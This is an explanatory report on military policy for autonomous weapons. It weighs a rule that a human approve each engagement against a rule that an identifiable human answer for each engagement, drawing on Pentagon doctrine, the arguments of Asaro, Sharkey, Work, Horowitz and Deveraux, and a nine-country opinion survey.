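# Human accountability and human authorisation of each attack in autonomous weapons

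## What happens in an engagement and what the two requirements demand

An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Some warships have carried guns of this kind since the 1980s, and newer drones can pick out vehicles on land with image-recognition software. Governments, armed forces, manufacturers and campaign groups disagree about what humans must do when such a weapon uses force. Some hold that a human must approve every use of force beforehand, while others hold that a human must answer for every use, even if nobody approved it individually.

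Public statements often blur the difference between the two requirements. In 2023 Trae Stephens, a co-founder of the American arms maker Anduril, spoke of "an accountable, responsible party in the loop" for all decisions that could involve killing. In October 2024 TechCrunch reported a company spokesperson's explanation that Stephens had meant only that someone is accountable, not that a human should always make the call. Slashdot's *Silicon Valley Is Debating If AI Weapons Should Be Allowed To Decide* reproduces the report at length. Another co-founder, Palmer Luckey, had just questioned the usual arguments against autonomous weapons and seemed to disagree with Stephens, but on the spokesperson's reading there was no disagreement.

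In this report, the authorisation requirement means that a human must approve each strike beforehand, and the accountability requirement means that an identifiable person must answer for each strike. A third position, the graded requirement, lets the number and kind of human decisions vary with the circumstances. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir and an investor in Anduril, came close to this position when he told TechCrunch that policymakers had a "sophisticated dial" to set rather than a yes-or-no question to answer.

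All three positions concern the engagement, meaning one use of force against one target, from finding it to striking it or breaking off. Duties under the law of war apply instead to the attack, which may contain many engagements. For example, a commander who sends thirty drones against an armoured column may be launching one attack with thirty engagements. A human could then have authorised the attack even though no human looked at any of the thirty targets.

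### The steps of an engagement

The US Army's targeting manual, *ATP 3-60*, lists six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Soldiers call this sequence the kill chain, as does The Lightning Press' *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*. Dividing it slightly differently, into finding, identifying, deciding, releasing, possibly aborting, and assessing, makes it easier to see where humans can make decisions. Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition to look for enemy tanks along a valley road. This type of drone circles over an area until it dives on a target.

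The drone's camera picks up something the size of a vehicle. Nobody needs to decide anything at that moment, because the decision about where to look came earlier. The next step is to identify whether the object is a tank and whose it is. Italy's comment on *AJP-3.9* (2016), NATO's targeting doctrine, places positive identification in the "fix" step for targets that come up during an operation. A human can identify the object from a video feed, or software can do it. Michael Horowitz, a professor who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote American policy on autonomous weapons, described one such software design to Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. An image classifier checks one picture after another until it registers a Russian tank, and the weapon destroys it. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine that opens the way to more use of AI in designating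 targets, as Amoussou (2026) reported in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, based on internal documents that Bloomberg had seen.

Deciding whether to strike is a separate matter from identification. A correctly identified tank may be standing beside an ambulance, or its crew may be climbing out with their hands up. Three principles of the law of war bear on the decision:

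- Distinction confines attacks to fighters and military objectives.
- Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive beside the military advantage that the attacker expects.
- Precaution obliges those who plan and decide on attacks to take feasible steps to verify targets and spare civilians.

In ordinary targeting, analysts verify the intelligence, lawyers review the strike and a commander makes the final decision, according to Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle*. Supporters of the authorisation requirement want this step to include a guidance point, which the system may not pass without a human decision.

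For the drone, release is the start of the dive, after the target has been found and identified. With other weapons, release comes first. A pilot who believes that an enemy radar is a legitimate target launches a radar-homing missile, which flies some distance, switches on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it. Horowitz pointed out to Schneider that the radar might be on top of a school or a hospital, and that no human supervises the missile after launch. The pilot makes a real decision, but it is based on what the pilot knew before the missile began its own search.

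A person can abort an attack only if the link works and there is enough time to use it. Some Ukrainian drones now continue to the target on their own if jamming cuts the link in the last kilometre. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive on developing and fielding these weapons, covers such cases. If a system cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended, it must break off or get further input from the operator before continuing. A weapon built to this rule can operate without any approval while it stays within those limits.

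In the last stage, assessment, someone checks what the strike hit and considers whether to strike again. This comes too late to help the people at the target, but the recordings and logs from this stage provide much of the evidence for any later inquiry.

Many of the human decisions that shape an engagement come months or years before it. Engineers choose the images from which the software learns what a tank looks like. Testers decide whether it performs well enough against an enemy who is trying to fool it. Unless an exemption applies, three senior Pentagon officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The commander then sets the task, for example to attack only tanks along eight kilometres of road for forty minutes. *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, a training card for project teams in the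 British Ministry of Defence, treats all of this as part of human control, from the political decisions that precede research through to use.

These early decisions each cover many engagements. The Department of Defense explains in its glossary that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission. A force cannot meet its mission by never firing, so someone accepts a rate of error. Suppose the accepted rate is one mistaken strike in 200 and a force launches 1,000 drones, each of which strikes once. The expected number of mistaken strikes is 1,000 × 1/200 = 5, and nobody picked any of those five targets, although identifiable people accepted the rate.

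### Autonomous, semi-autonomous and the loop

The American definitions depend on who selects the target. An autonomous weapon can select targets itself once activated. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. It may still track and identify possible targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer to impact on its own. A specific target group is a discrete collection, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and not a model of tank. The drone over the valley road is therefore autonomous, because it looks for any enemy tank that comes along. It would be semi-autonomous if an operator first picked out one tank on a screen and sent the drone to it.

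A weapon can count as "semi-autonomous" without a human approving each engagement. An operator who selects a formation of ten tanks makes one decision, which may lead to ten engagements. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The definition of "semi-autonomous" leaves unclear whether the swarm may hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. It is also unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be accountable for an unlawful strike.

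Much of the public debate uses a different vocabulary, which places the human in, on or out of a "loop" of decision-making.

| Position | What the human does | Nearest Pentagon class | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approves the target; the weapon cannot strike without this | Semi-autonomous | An operator confirms a tank on a screen before the drone dives |
| On the loop | Watches and can stop the weapon | Operator-supervised autonomous | A ship's gun on automatic, with an officer at the console |
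| Out of the loop | Has no part after activation | Autonomous, without supervision | A drone that hunts for radar emitters by itself |

An operator-supervised weapon is still an autonomous weapon under the American definitions. The operator can end an engagement, but the weapon can begin one without the operator's approval.

Writers do not apply the loop terms consistently. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, classes semi-autonomous weapons as on the loop, while Just Security classes them as in the loop. The entry also counts the US Navy's Phalanx gun as out of the loop, because a human may be able to watch it but cannot react nearly as fast. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design I* calls Anduril's Lattice software "human-on-the-loop" but adds that the AI only proposes actions and does not authorise lethal force, which most people would call in the loop. Anduril marketed its Altius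 drones as having an operator on the loop, and they can carry out a whole mission alone. The operator must make the final call on each potential target, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, but a buyer could change that practice without changing the drone.

Part of the trouble is that people mean different things by "the loop", so anyone who promises to keep a human in it should be ready to say what they mean. The British training card uses the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, determines that it is hostile and releases the missile, which then flies to a set volume of space, turns on its own radar, detects the aircraft and calculates how to intercept it. The pilot is in the loop if the term refers to the decision to launch, but not if it refers to the final guidance to the target.

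### Control, responsibility and accountability

Official texts also differ in what they require of the human. According to The Cove, a professional journal of the Australian Army, American policy calls for judgment, British policy calls for "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's principles state that "clear human responsibility shall apply". Suppose the drone over the valley road mistakes a tractor for a tank and kills the farmer.

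Oversight means watching a system while it acts, with the power to approve, correct or stop it. An officer has oversight if they are following the drone's video and have a working abort key. Control is broader and covers any power to determine what the system does, including power exercised beforehand. The commander who drew the search area has some control even if the video link is down.

Causal responsibility means having helped to cause an outcome. The engineer, the commander and perhaps an enemy who jammed the link all have some, but this does not establish whether they are to blame. Moral responsibility means deserving blame or credit for the outcome, which ordinarily requires some knowledge of what one was doing and some freedom to do otherwise.

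Legal liability is exposure to a penalty or a duty to pay under a specific legal rule. A state may owe compensation for the farmer's death even if no individual deserves blame, and a careless officer may escape punishment because no offence fits the facts. Accountability is the obligation to explain a decision and to bear consequences for it. Someone must have the authority to demand the explanation, and the process can begin before it is known whether anyone is to blame.

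### Where the two requirements come apart

In much of ordinary warfare, the person who approves an attack is also accountable for it. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that enemy fighters were approaching, and Ramos authorised the platoon to engage. It fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told the commander that it had been "my decision and my responsibility". Because the same officer had approved the attack and accepted responsibility for it, nobody had to ask whether approval or accountability mattered more.

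Autonomous weapons make it easy to meet one requirement without the other. Suppose too many missiles approach a ship at once, and the captain switches its defensive gun to automatic. In the next minute the gun fires at eight objects, the last of which is a medical helicopter. The captain approved none of the eight targets, so the authorisation requirement is not met. The accountability requirement is met, because navy rules make the captain answerable for the gun in automatic mode, and a board of inquiry demands to know why it was in that mode with friendly aircraft nearby. The board can end the captain's career over the answer.

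Suppose that the same gun cannot fire until a sailor presses a button for each target. The sailor presses it eight times, and the gun shoots down the helicopter. This navy keeps no record of who sat at the console, the sailor's superiors blame the display, and no one opens an inquiry. A human authorised each attack, but no one is held accountable for any of them. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, describes how leaders could reach a similar result by treating a machine's output as "moral insulation". Confidence scores and procedural checks distance the decision-maker from the killing, so that the violence feels "technically authorized rather than personally owned".

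To meet the authorisation requirement, a military must ensure that someone with the power to refuse decides whether to approve each attack before the weapon is released. To meet the accountability requirement, it must settle in advance who answers for each engagement, keep records that would let others reconstruct what happened, and give some authority the power to impose consequences. A force can do both, and many who insist on approval also want accountability. Some of them doubt that accountability can survive without approval. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) warns that opaque and unpredictable weapons would make it difficult to hold operators or developers accountable. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for a wrongful harm for which no one can fairly be held responsible.

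Official assurances tend to address only one of the two requirements. In 2026, when members of Congress were asking whether AI had contributed to a strike on an Iranian school, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told a Senate committee that "humans make decisions" and that AI was not making lethal ones. His statement concerns authorisation, but it does not specify whether a human approves each target or only the use of the system that finds them. The broadcaster KTVZ, which reported the exchange, noted that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions and their consequences. That rule concerns accountability, and a commander could satisfy it without having seen the target. The Pentagon's dispute that year with the AI company Anthropic involved the same question of wording. Anthropic's competitor OpenAI accepted "any lawful use" of its products.

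## The case for a human decision before every engagement

In 2009 four academics founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Its mission statement called for arms control talks and included the principle that "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people". In *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), the philosopher Peter Asaro, one of the founders, developed this principle into an argument for a treaty. He argues that states and individuals have a duty not to let an automated process start using lethal force unless humans have determined that the force is legitimate "in each and every case".

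This duty requires more than putting a person in the loop. Asaro says the person who decides must have time to deliberate, suitable training and good information, and must be accountable for the decision. An operator who has to press a button for each target on a fast-moving list "may be no better than an automaton". The duty covers only decisions to take human lives. Asaro leaves room for a treaty to exclude borderline cases such as anti-missile defences, so a ship's gun that fires at unmanned missiles might be exempt.

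### Noel Sharkey's five levels of control

Another founder, Noel Sharkey, in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, tried to say how much human involvement is enough. The guide addresses governments that discuss these weapons under a UN treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It adapts five levels from research on how people supervise machines:

1. A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
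2. A program lists targets and a human chooses which to attack.
3. A program selects a target and a human must approve it before the attack.
4. A program selects a target and a human has a limited time to veto it.
5. A program selects a target and attacks without human involvement.

Sharkey judges the levels of human control by whether they leave room for slow, deliberate reasoning. Fast, automatic reasoning is good enough for riding a bicycle, but it tends to suppress doubt, invent intentions and ignore missing evidence. Someone who sees people loading muckrakes onto a truck may mistake the tools for rifles. A man firing a gun may look like a fighter until the observer notices that he is shooting at a wolf among his goats.

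Level 1 is the ideal. The person knows what is happening in the target area at the time of the attack, can react to changes, has time to weigh the need for the attack against the likely harm, and can call the attack off. Level 2 could be acceptable if the person deliberates about the options, although people are tempted to take whatever is at the top of a ranked list.

Sharkey rejects level 3 because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and neglect evidence against it. Experiments have found this bias in operators at this level. Level 4 adds time pressure, and the attack goes ahead unless someone objects, even though the law of war requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian if they are in doubt. Sharkey blames this kind of control for the Patriot missile system's attacks on friendly aircraft in Iraq. He objects to level 5 solely because no human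 takes part in selecting the target or applying the force.

Most people would take a rule that a human must approve every strike to mean level 3, which Sharkey, one of the main advocates of human control, considers inadequate. Levels 2 and 3 also differ little, since a list with one entry is a request for approval. Sharkey's objection to level 3 depends on how operators behave, so a better display or more time to decide might weaken it.

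The conditions for level 1 are very demanding. Sharkey wants whoever starts an attack to be fully aware of what is happening around the target and what it means. Few officers who order artillery fire at a distant road junction have anything close to that awareness. If human control requires it, many attacks with ordinary weapons are not under human control either.

### Consideration for the person killed

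The best-known argument for a human decision appeals to dignity:

1. It is wrong to kill a person unless someone has considered that person's life and judged that there is sufficient reason to take it.
2. A machine can sort people into categories, but it cannot consider a life in this sense.
3. Therefore a human must consider each person before a weapon kills them.

Asaro defends the first premise by comparing killing in war with a trial. A defendant has a right to question the rules and how the court applies them, and to appeal to another human's understanding. A program would not be an acceptable replacement for the judge, however accurate it was. Asaro argues that the principle of distinction likewise requires soldiers to consider the lives at stake as well as to tell fighters from civilians.

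The second premise has had prominent support at the United Nations. In his 2013 *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, Christof Heyns warned that robots should perhaps never have the power of life and death over human beings. His reason, quoted in JURIST's *UN rights expert calls for ban on lethal autonomous robotics* (2013), was that machines "lack morality and mortality".

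Heyns used his strongest language about policing. According to *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a post on the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) blog, Heyns called using unmanned systems to deliver force in law enforcement an "affront to human dignity". WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reports that Heyns extended the right to dignity to combatants as well. That is harder to defend, because the law of war lets soldiers attack enemy fighters for belonging to the enemy's forces, whatever each of them is doing at the time. A police officer may shoot only because of what a particular person is doing, and so has to consider that person.

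Ordinary weapons also kill people whom nobody has considered. Artillery crews shell map references at night, and a mine kills whoever steps on it. Amanda Sharkey (2018) concludes that opponents of autonomous weapons should not rely on dignity alone, because the concept is ambiguous and other weapons also compromise dignity. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, by contrast, puts dignity first.

Asaro can answer the point about mines, because he accepts that they are forerunners of autonomous weapons and cites the international ban on landmines as a precedent. Artillery is a harder case for him. An officer who orders shelling judges who is likely to be at that place at that hour. A commander who sends a drone to look for tanks along one road for forty minutes makes a similar judgement, and the drone also checks for a tank before it dives. If the shelling shows enough respect for the people it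 kills, it is hard to see why the drone attack does not. Anyone who makes the dignity argument must either condemn much of existing warfare or accept that a commander can consider people as members of a group. If they accept this, the argument does not require a human decision before each engagement.

In a different objection, the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that critics of machine killing wrongly assume that a weapon "decides" to kill in much the same way as a human does. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) replies that the critics need no such assumption. Their complaint is that a machine takes over a role that people had understood to rest on human judgement, which is true whatever happens inside the machine.

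The most practical objection is that a machine might make fewer mistakes than a human. CNA (2018), an American defence research organisation, recommended that governments concentrate on reducing mistaken engagements rather than on processes such as human control. Some opponents, including Shany (2025) in *Programmed to Obey*, argue against autonomous weapons even if they follow the rules of war better than humans do. Asaro answers that an accurate machine could just as well advise a human, who would still make the decision.

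An operator who can only approve or refuse strikes cannot add new targets, which strengthens that answer. Suppose again that 1,000 drones would make five mistaken strikes and 995 correct ones. Operators who review every target might refuse two of the mistaken strikes and, out of caution, 100 of the correct ones, leaving three mistaken strikes and 895 correct ones. The review would save the people at two targets, but 100 enemy vehicles would survive and might go on to kill. This assumes that nothing changes at the target during the review and that the designers do not accept more mistakes from the software because a human will check its targets.

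### Noticing surrender, wounds and mistakes

A lawful target can become an unlawful one within seconds. A tank crew may climb out with their hands up, or an earlier strike may have left them too badly hurt to fight. The law protects them in either case, and attackers must call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is protected. Supporters of the authorisation requirement argue that recognising surrender, injury or a mistake requires understanding what people are doing and why, and that only a person watching at the time can do this. They conclude that someone must look at each target just before the weapon strikes.

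The premise is plausible in a crowded street. Ramos, the former Ranger platoon leader, gives the example of a child crouching by a road, who might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Asaro cites Red Cross guidance that civilians lose their protection by taking part in hostilities only if their act is likely to cause enough harm, would cause it directly, and is designed to help one side against the other. A person who fires in self-defence against unlawful violence does not meet the third condition, though a camera may show only someone with a gun.

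However, a person can act on a surrender only if the picture arrives in time and the weapon can still respond. A pilot who has launched a radar-homing missile is no more able than a machine to see that the radar stands on a hospital. Testing can also confirm or refute the claim that software cannot recognise surrender or injury. Asaro predicted in 2012 that machines would not match human performance "for some time to come", but this prediction cannot establish what current systems can do.

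Ramos's mistaken order to fire, which wounded two Rangers, is a useful test of the argument because a human made the decision. The platoon was twenty hours into a twenty-seven-hour firefight. It had taken casualties and climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet, and smoke from a burning ammunition store was drifting up the ridge. But Ramos had air support, radio contact and highly trained soldiers.

The person who approved the fire was experienced, at the scene and able to refuse, so the incident shows that human approval does not reliably prevent mistakes. Although no computer was proposing targets, the incident also fits Noel Sharkey's description of fast reasoning, which favours whatever confirms an existing belief.

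Ramos nevertheless concludes that humans should keep the decision because "AI computes; it does not judge". Ramos thinks AI that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but that it should only inform the person in charge. The story gives some support to the idea that such AI could have helped, but no evidence that its role should stop there, because nobody knows what an autonomous weapon would have done on the same ridge. The story is also one officer's recollection of a single engagement seventeen years earlier.

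Ramos does not ask for a human decision everywhere either. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, where there is little to confuse a sensor, but objects to their use in close combat on the ground. This position is closer to the graded requirement than to a rule for every engagement.

### How much one decision can cover

A commander who orders drones to destroy any enemy tank in a whole province for a month has made a decision, but it is hard to call it a decision to strike the tank that one of them finds three weeks later. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, turned this thought into an argument for delegates at a UN meeting in Geneva. Moyes is managing partner of Article 36, a British organisation that had called for meaningful human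 control "over individual attacks". Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. The law of war requires humans to apply their judgement to each attack.
2. To judge an attack, a commander must be able to predict roughly what the weapon will do, and this depends on knowing the place and time in which it will operate.
3. The wider the area and the longer the period, the less the commander knows about the circumstances of any one strike.
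4. Therefore a single order cannot cover a very wide area or a very long period, and a weapon may not move from one attack to the next without a new human order.

To illustrate the third premise, suppose one commander confines a drone to eight kilometres of road for forty minutes, which makes 8 × 40 = 320 kilometre-minutes. A second commander allows eighty kilometres and three days, or 80 × 4,320 = 345,600 kilometre-minutes. If an unexpected civilian vehicle turns up once in every 3,200 kilometre-minutes, the first drone will encounter an average of 0.1 such vehicles and the second 108. The second commander knows that civilians will appear, but not where or when.

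Roff and Moyes also argue that a promise to obey the law is not enough, because militaries could stretch the word "attack" as their weapons became able to strike over larger areas, until one attack took in a whole campaign. They therefore insist on human control at the tactical level, where soldiers fight particular actions, and say that orders from higher headquarters cannot replace it. In 2016, Human Rights Watch also argued for a ban on weapons that lack meaningful human control over individual attacks.

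But one attack may contain many engagements. Roff and Moyes acknowledge this and add that nobody has defined in practical terms how far apart the targets may be or how long the attack may last. A commander who sends thirty drones against an armoured column could meet their requirement with a single decision. Their argument rules out very broad orders, but it does not show that a human must approve each of the thirty strikes.

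A critic can also accept the first three premises but choose another remedy. If broad orders leave the commander ignorant, the military could limit where and for how long the weapon operates instead of asking someone to approve each target. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, goes further and urges the Pentagon to define appropriate human judgement for the whole engagement process rather than fixate on what an operator can do after activating the weapon. Roff and Moyes would agree that control begins with design and training, and they treat accountability afterwards as part of it. Unlike Deveraux, they hold that the tactical decision must be made anew for each attack.

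### Public conscience and the nine-country survey

The last argument draws on the Martens Clause, which the Russian diplomat Friedrich Martens proposed for the Hague Convention of 1899 and which later treaties repeat. Where no treaty rule covers a case, the clause protects people through established custom, "the principles of humanity" and the dictates of public conscience. Campaigners add that public conscience rejects killing by machines, and conclude that the law already counts against it, even without a treaty ban.

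Lawyers disagree about whether the Martens clause can prohibit a weapon by itself or only guides how they read other rules. In 1996 the International Court of Justice called the clause an effective means of dealing with rapid changes in military technology, but found no comprehensive ban on nuclear weapons in existing law. The factual premise is easier to test. Asaro based it partly on his own conversations with the public, but there is now better evidence.

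For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries through Ipsos between January and March 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three were not lethal: analysing satellite images, recommending evacuation routes and jamming enemy communications with drones. In the other three, AI identified targets for air strikes, suggested attack options during combat, or ran a defence system that destroyed enemy units "without human intervention". Respondents also indicated how far they agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control.

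| Country | Agreement that machines should never decide on life and death without human control | Support for AI that suggests attack options | Support for a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 6.13 | 4.45 | 3.89 |
| Germany | 6.17 | 4.80 | 4.15 |
| Finland | 6.12 | 4.58 | 4.22 |
| United States | 6.05 | 4.83 | 4.31 |
| France | 6.12 | 4.93 | 4.42 |
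| Italy | 6.14 | 4.93 | 4.65 |
| Spain | 6.09 | 5.12 | 4.87 |
| China | 5.49 | 5.40 | 4.98 |
| Taiwan | 5.71 | 5.28 | 5.06 |

The autonomous defence system was the least popular of the six uses in every country, but its average rating fell below the scale's midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom. People in the same countries agreed strongly with the general principle. Campaigners can therefore cite the first column of figures, while their opponents can cite the last. The wording probably explains some of the gap. The item describes a defensive system that attacks "enemy units", and Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive weapon would have met more principled opposition.

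People who objected to lethal autonomy on principle rated the autonomous system lower, but their general opinion of AI mattered more. An increase of one standard deviation in principled opposition was associated with a rating 0.17 points lower, while the same increase in belief that AI benefits society was associated with a rating 0.74 points higher. The averages may also overstate support, because across the survey people with stronger principled objections were more likely to leave all six uses unrated. In France, 28.5% of respondents said they could not assess any of the six, compared with 6.6% in China.

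None of the questions measures whether respondents think a human should approve each engagement. The researchers class the item on attack options as a case with a human in the loop, but its wording does not specify that anyone approves each strike. The item on the autonomous system does not specify whether a commander has set limits beforehand or will answer for the result. Someone who wants "human control" over life-and-death decisions might mean either arrangement. To separate support for authorisation from support for accountability, researchers would have to describe the same weapon twice, once with an operator who approves every target and once with a commander who sets its limits and answers for what it hits.

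## The case for an answerable human without approval of every engagement

Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy secretary of defence, stated the accountability requirement in remarks quoted in War Room (2026), the online journal of the US Army War College: "There is always a human responsible for the use of force. Full stop."

Robert Work, who had held the same post a few years earlier, gave the fullest reasoning for this position in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). He argues that only humans may decide to start a sequence of actions that could kill someone, and that they cannot pass responsibility for that decision to a machine. Before deciding, they must know enough about the weapon's expected performance, the target and the surroundings, including whether civilians are likely to be there. The weapon may then finish the sequence alone,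 within the limits they have set. If it strikes civilians by mistake, the military must investigate.

Work's main example is a cluster weapon that American forces used in Iraq in 2003. It steers itself to a group of vehicles and releases forty small warheads, each of which picks out an armoured vehicle with laser and infrared sensors. The warheads strike within seconds, so requiring a human to approve each strike would take forty operators for one bomb. Work fears that such a requirement would lead commanders to use less precise, unguided weapons. In the Second World War, half of the bombs that American aircraft dropped on Germany exploded more than 3,300 feet from their targets, hitting things that nobody had approved.

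The example makes a good case against requiring forty approvals. However, a human had already chosen the group of vehicles, and one bomb covers an area of only about 1,500 by 500 feet. Work also describes a small missile that could search 62 square miles for missile launchers, about 2,300 times that area. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders worried about mistaken strikes. Approving each target would have been a burden with either weapon, but the person launching the bomb knows more about what it will hit. The burden of approval is therefore not enough to prove that a human needs to approve only the launch.

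Armed forces already hold people accountable for things they did not approve. In Filler's example, a ship's captain is asleep when the crew negligently causes a collision. The US Navy relieves the captain of command anyway, because a captain is supposed to build a crew that can act responsibly without constant supervision. A commander who must answer for an autonomous weapon in the same way has a strong reason to care about its testing, its limits and its operators' training. An operator who only approves targets controls none of these, and Filler warns that leaders may shift blame onto operators who had no practical ability to intervene.

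The comparison is weaker because the officer on watch also answers for the collision and could have steered differently, whereas an autonomous weapon can make a mistake without anyone under the commander making the decision. The navy also does not need to prove that the captain caused the collision. The example therefore supports making someone answer, but it does not show that whoever answers deserves the blame.

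Filler argues that commanders accept avoidable harm if they rely on a less discriminating human process when a more precise and tightly constrained autonomous weapon is available. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which advised the US government, said that well-designed systems could reduce accidental engagements and allow detailed audits of operators and their superiors. But, as Filler points out, an audit trail is only evidence, and someone still has to use it to hold a commander to account.

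### Which loop?

Joseph Chapa, a US Air Force officer, was the Department of the Air Force's first chief responsible AI ethics officer. In the magazine Providence in 2024, Chapa recalled that Pentagon officials had often assured worried audiences that policy would always keep a human in the loop. No such policy exists, except for nuclear weapons, and Chapa thinks it would be the wrong safeguard anyway.

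Chapa's example is the AMRAAM, the air-to-air missile on the British training card. The same pilot firing the same missile is in the loop if the loop includes the launch, but not if it includes only the final guidance. A rule that every weapon needs a human in the loop could therefore ban a missile that has been in service for decades or permit any weapon that somebody launches, depending on what the loop includes.

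Chapa also objects that the phrase starts from a task for the machine and then looks for a place for the human. If war is a human endeavour, planners should first define the human's task and then ask where a machine could help.

Supporters of the authorisation requirement can reply by specifying which loop they mean. If being in the loop means choosing the individual target, the AMRAAM pilot is in it, because the pilot judged a particular aircraft to be hostile before releasing the missile. The commander who sends a drone to look for tanks along a valley road is not, because there was no particular tank to judge at launch. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) also wants the Pentagon to stop assessing AI by the human's place in a loop, but argues for meaningful human control, so giving up the phrase "in the loop" does not settle how much the human must decide.

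### A missile, an aircraft and a tank

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems: No Human-in-the-Loop Required*, Horowitz (2025) proposes replacing the term "loop" with "human judgment", meaning an informed human decision before the use of force. Three hypothetical weapons illustrate what this would involve.

Horowitz considers an air-to-air missile for places where communication is impossible. A commander authorises the use of force, and an operator launches the missile. Its seeker then looks for a target using a computer-vision algorithm, and nobody can overrule it. The commander answers for authorising force, and the operator answers for judging that this was the time and place to launch. Horowitz sees no difference from an AMRAAM except that the seeker is smarter. He is right if the operator has already identified an enemy aircraft. If the missile has to find one for itself, the operator answers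 only for a judgement about what is likely to be in that part of the sky.

The next weapon is an uncrewed combat aircraft, a type the US Air Force is developing to fly with a human pilot who oversees its use of force. Horowitz imagines a later generation that may attack enemy bombers by itself in an active war zone. Testers would have shown that its software can target those bombers accurately. A commander would authorise it for a particular mission, and it would launch missiles at bombers as it identified them. No human would launch the individual missiles, so the commander would answer for every one. If four such aircraft fired two missiles each, one decision would cover eight engagements.

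An autonomous tank is a harder case because it could meet many kinds of targets and circumstances. Horowitz expects that, unless AI advances substantially, such a tank would have extensive human oversight and a more limited set of missions. The commander would still answer for sending it, and a supervisor would presumably answer for failing to stop it. Horowitz does not say whether anyone would have to approve each shot.

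Horowitz's rule of thumb is that the "cleaner" the battlefield, the easier it is to imagine autonomous weapons working well without reducing human accountability. This is a significant concession that a commander's decision to authorise force is not always sufficient. A commander makes that decision in all three cases, yet the tank needs more oversight than the aircraft because the commander is less able to predict what the tank will shoot at.

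### Deveraux's four pillars

If so much depends on the decision before launch, someone must define what a commander has to do before making it. American policy sets out how developers get approval for an autonomous weapon but contains little about how commanders may use one. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, US Army strategist Deveraux (2026) found the word "appropriate" nearly two dozen times in the Pentagon's directive. Deveraux proposes to supply the missing guidance with rules on certification, authority, restrictions and accountability.

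Certification applies to the people who plan for the weapons' use and operate them. One organisation, such as the Army's centre for artillery or for aviation, would be in charge of doctrine and training. Operators would need to complete academic work and pass simulated missions to earn a formal qualification. Soldiers with technical training in AI could assist them.

Deveraux argues that when a certified staff has planned a lawful engagement, the planning already provides the human judgment that policy requires, as it does for other munitions. A division or joint task force might have authority to release weapons that search for targets deep in enemy territory, while brigades or even battalions could release less controversial ones. If only the secretary of war could approve a launch, forces could seldom use these weapons.

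The Pentagon could also impose general restrictions, for example by forbidding attacks on people or on wheeled vehicles that are easy to confuse with civilian ones. Deveraux would leave most limits to the plan for each mission, and suggests a checklist that makes the staff settle:

- where the weapon may fly and attack, and how long it may operate without human contact;
- which targets it may attack in each phase of the operation;
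- why the situation warrants an autonomous weapon, for example because communications are poor, the unit has no air support or it is in extreme danger.

Deveraux accepts that mistaken strikes will happen and does not think a commander or operator should lose their job over every one. Investigators with technical expertise would examine the whole mission, from target identification to the choice of weapon and the final decisions. Developers, trainers and users would learn from a database of mishaps similar to the military's aviation safety records.

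These measures are better suited to preventing future mistakes than to making anyone bear the consequences of past ones. For consequences, Deveraux relies on existing military procedures and quotes an American proposal for "disciplinary and punitive measures as appropriate", which repeats the word "appropriate" that made the directive vague. The authority pillar has a similar weakness. Trained staff can follow every step of a planning process and still produce a bad plan. Following the process shows that they had an opportunity to exercise judgement, but not that they exercised it well.

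### A minefield in the air

Deveraux applies the framework to three kinds of mission: hunting critical targets, protecting forces and denying terrain to the enemy. Mines are the traditional way to deny terrain. The US Navy's Cold War CAPTOR mine waited deep underwater, listened for submarines and released a torpedo to attack one. Although no human chose which submarine it attacked, people decided where to lay it and designed it to ignore surface ships.

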